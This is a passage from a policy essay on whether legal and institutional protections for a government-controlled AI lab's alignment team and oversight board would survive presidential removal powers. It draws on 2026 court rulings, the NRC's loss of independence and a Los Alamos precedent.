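A government with the power to take over a lab could also cancel the protections it had promised the staff. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a precedent that had protected independent agencies for 91 years, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A president could probably do the same to members of an AI board who refused to approve a training run. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes an exception for the Federal Reserve, but Congress would struggle to persuade the courts that an AI board deserved one too.

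The NRC itself has lost much of its independence. *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Trump has fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required the White House to review all the agency's draft rules. Inspectors general are vulnerable too. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required.

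Some protections would be harder to remove than others. A president can cancel an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Officials cannot easily take back money they have already paid to researchers, and a team that has practised a handover plan would still know how to carry it out. A contractor with its own lawyers could sue over a broken agreement. A law could also require the president to give Congress public notice within a few days of overruling or dismissing the board, though this would not prevent the president from doing either.

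These safeguards would not stop a government determined to silence its alignment team. They would be more useful with officials who wanted the team to succeed but were in a hurry. Los Alamos lost its safety engineer as a result of the 1946 reorganization, though nobody appears to have wanted a more dangerous laboratory. A written rule that somebody had to repeal in public might have made the managers stop and think.
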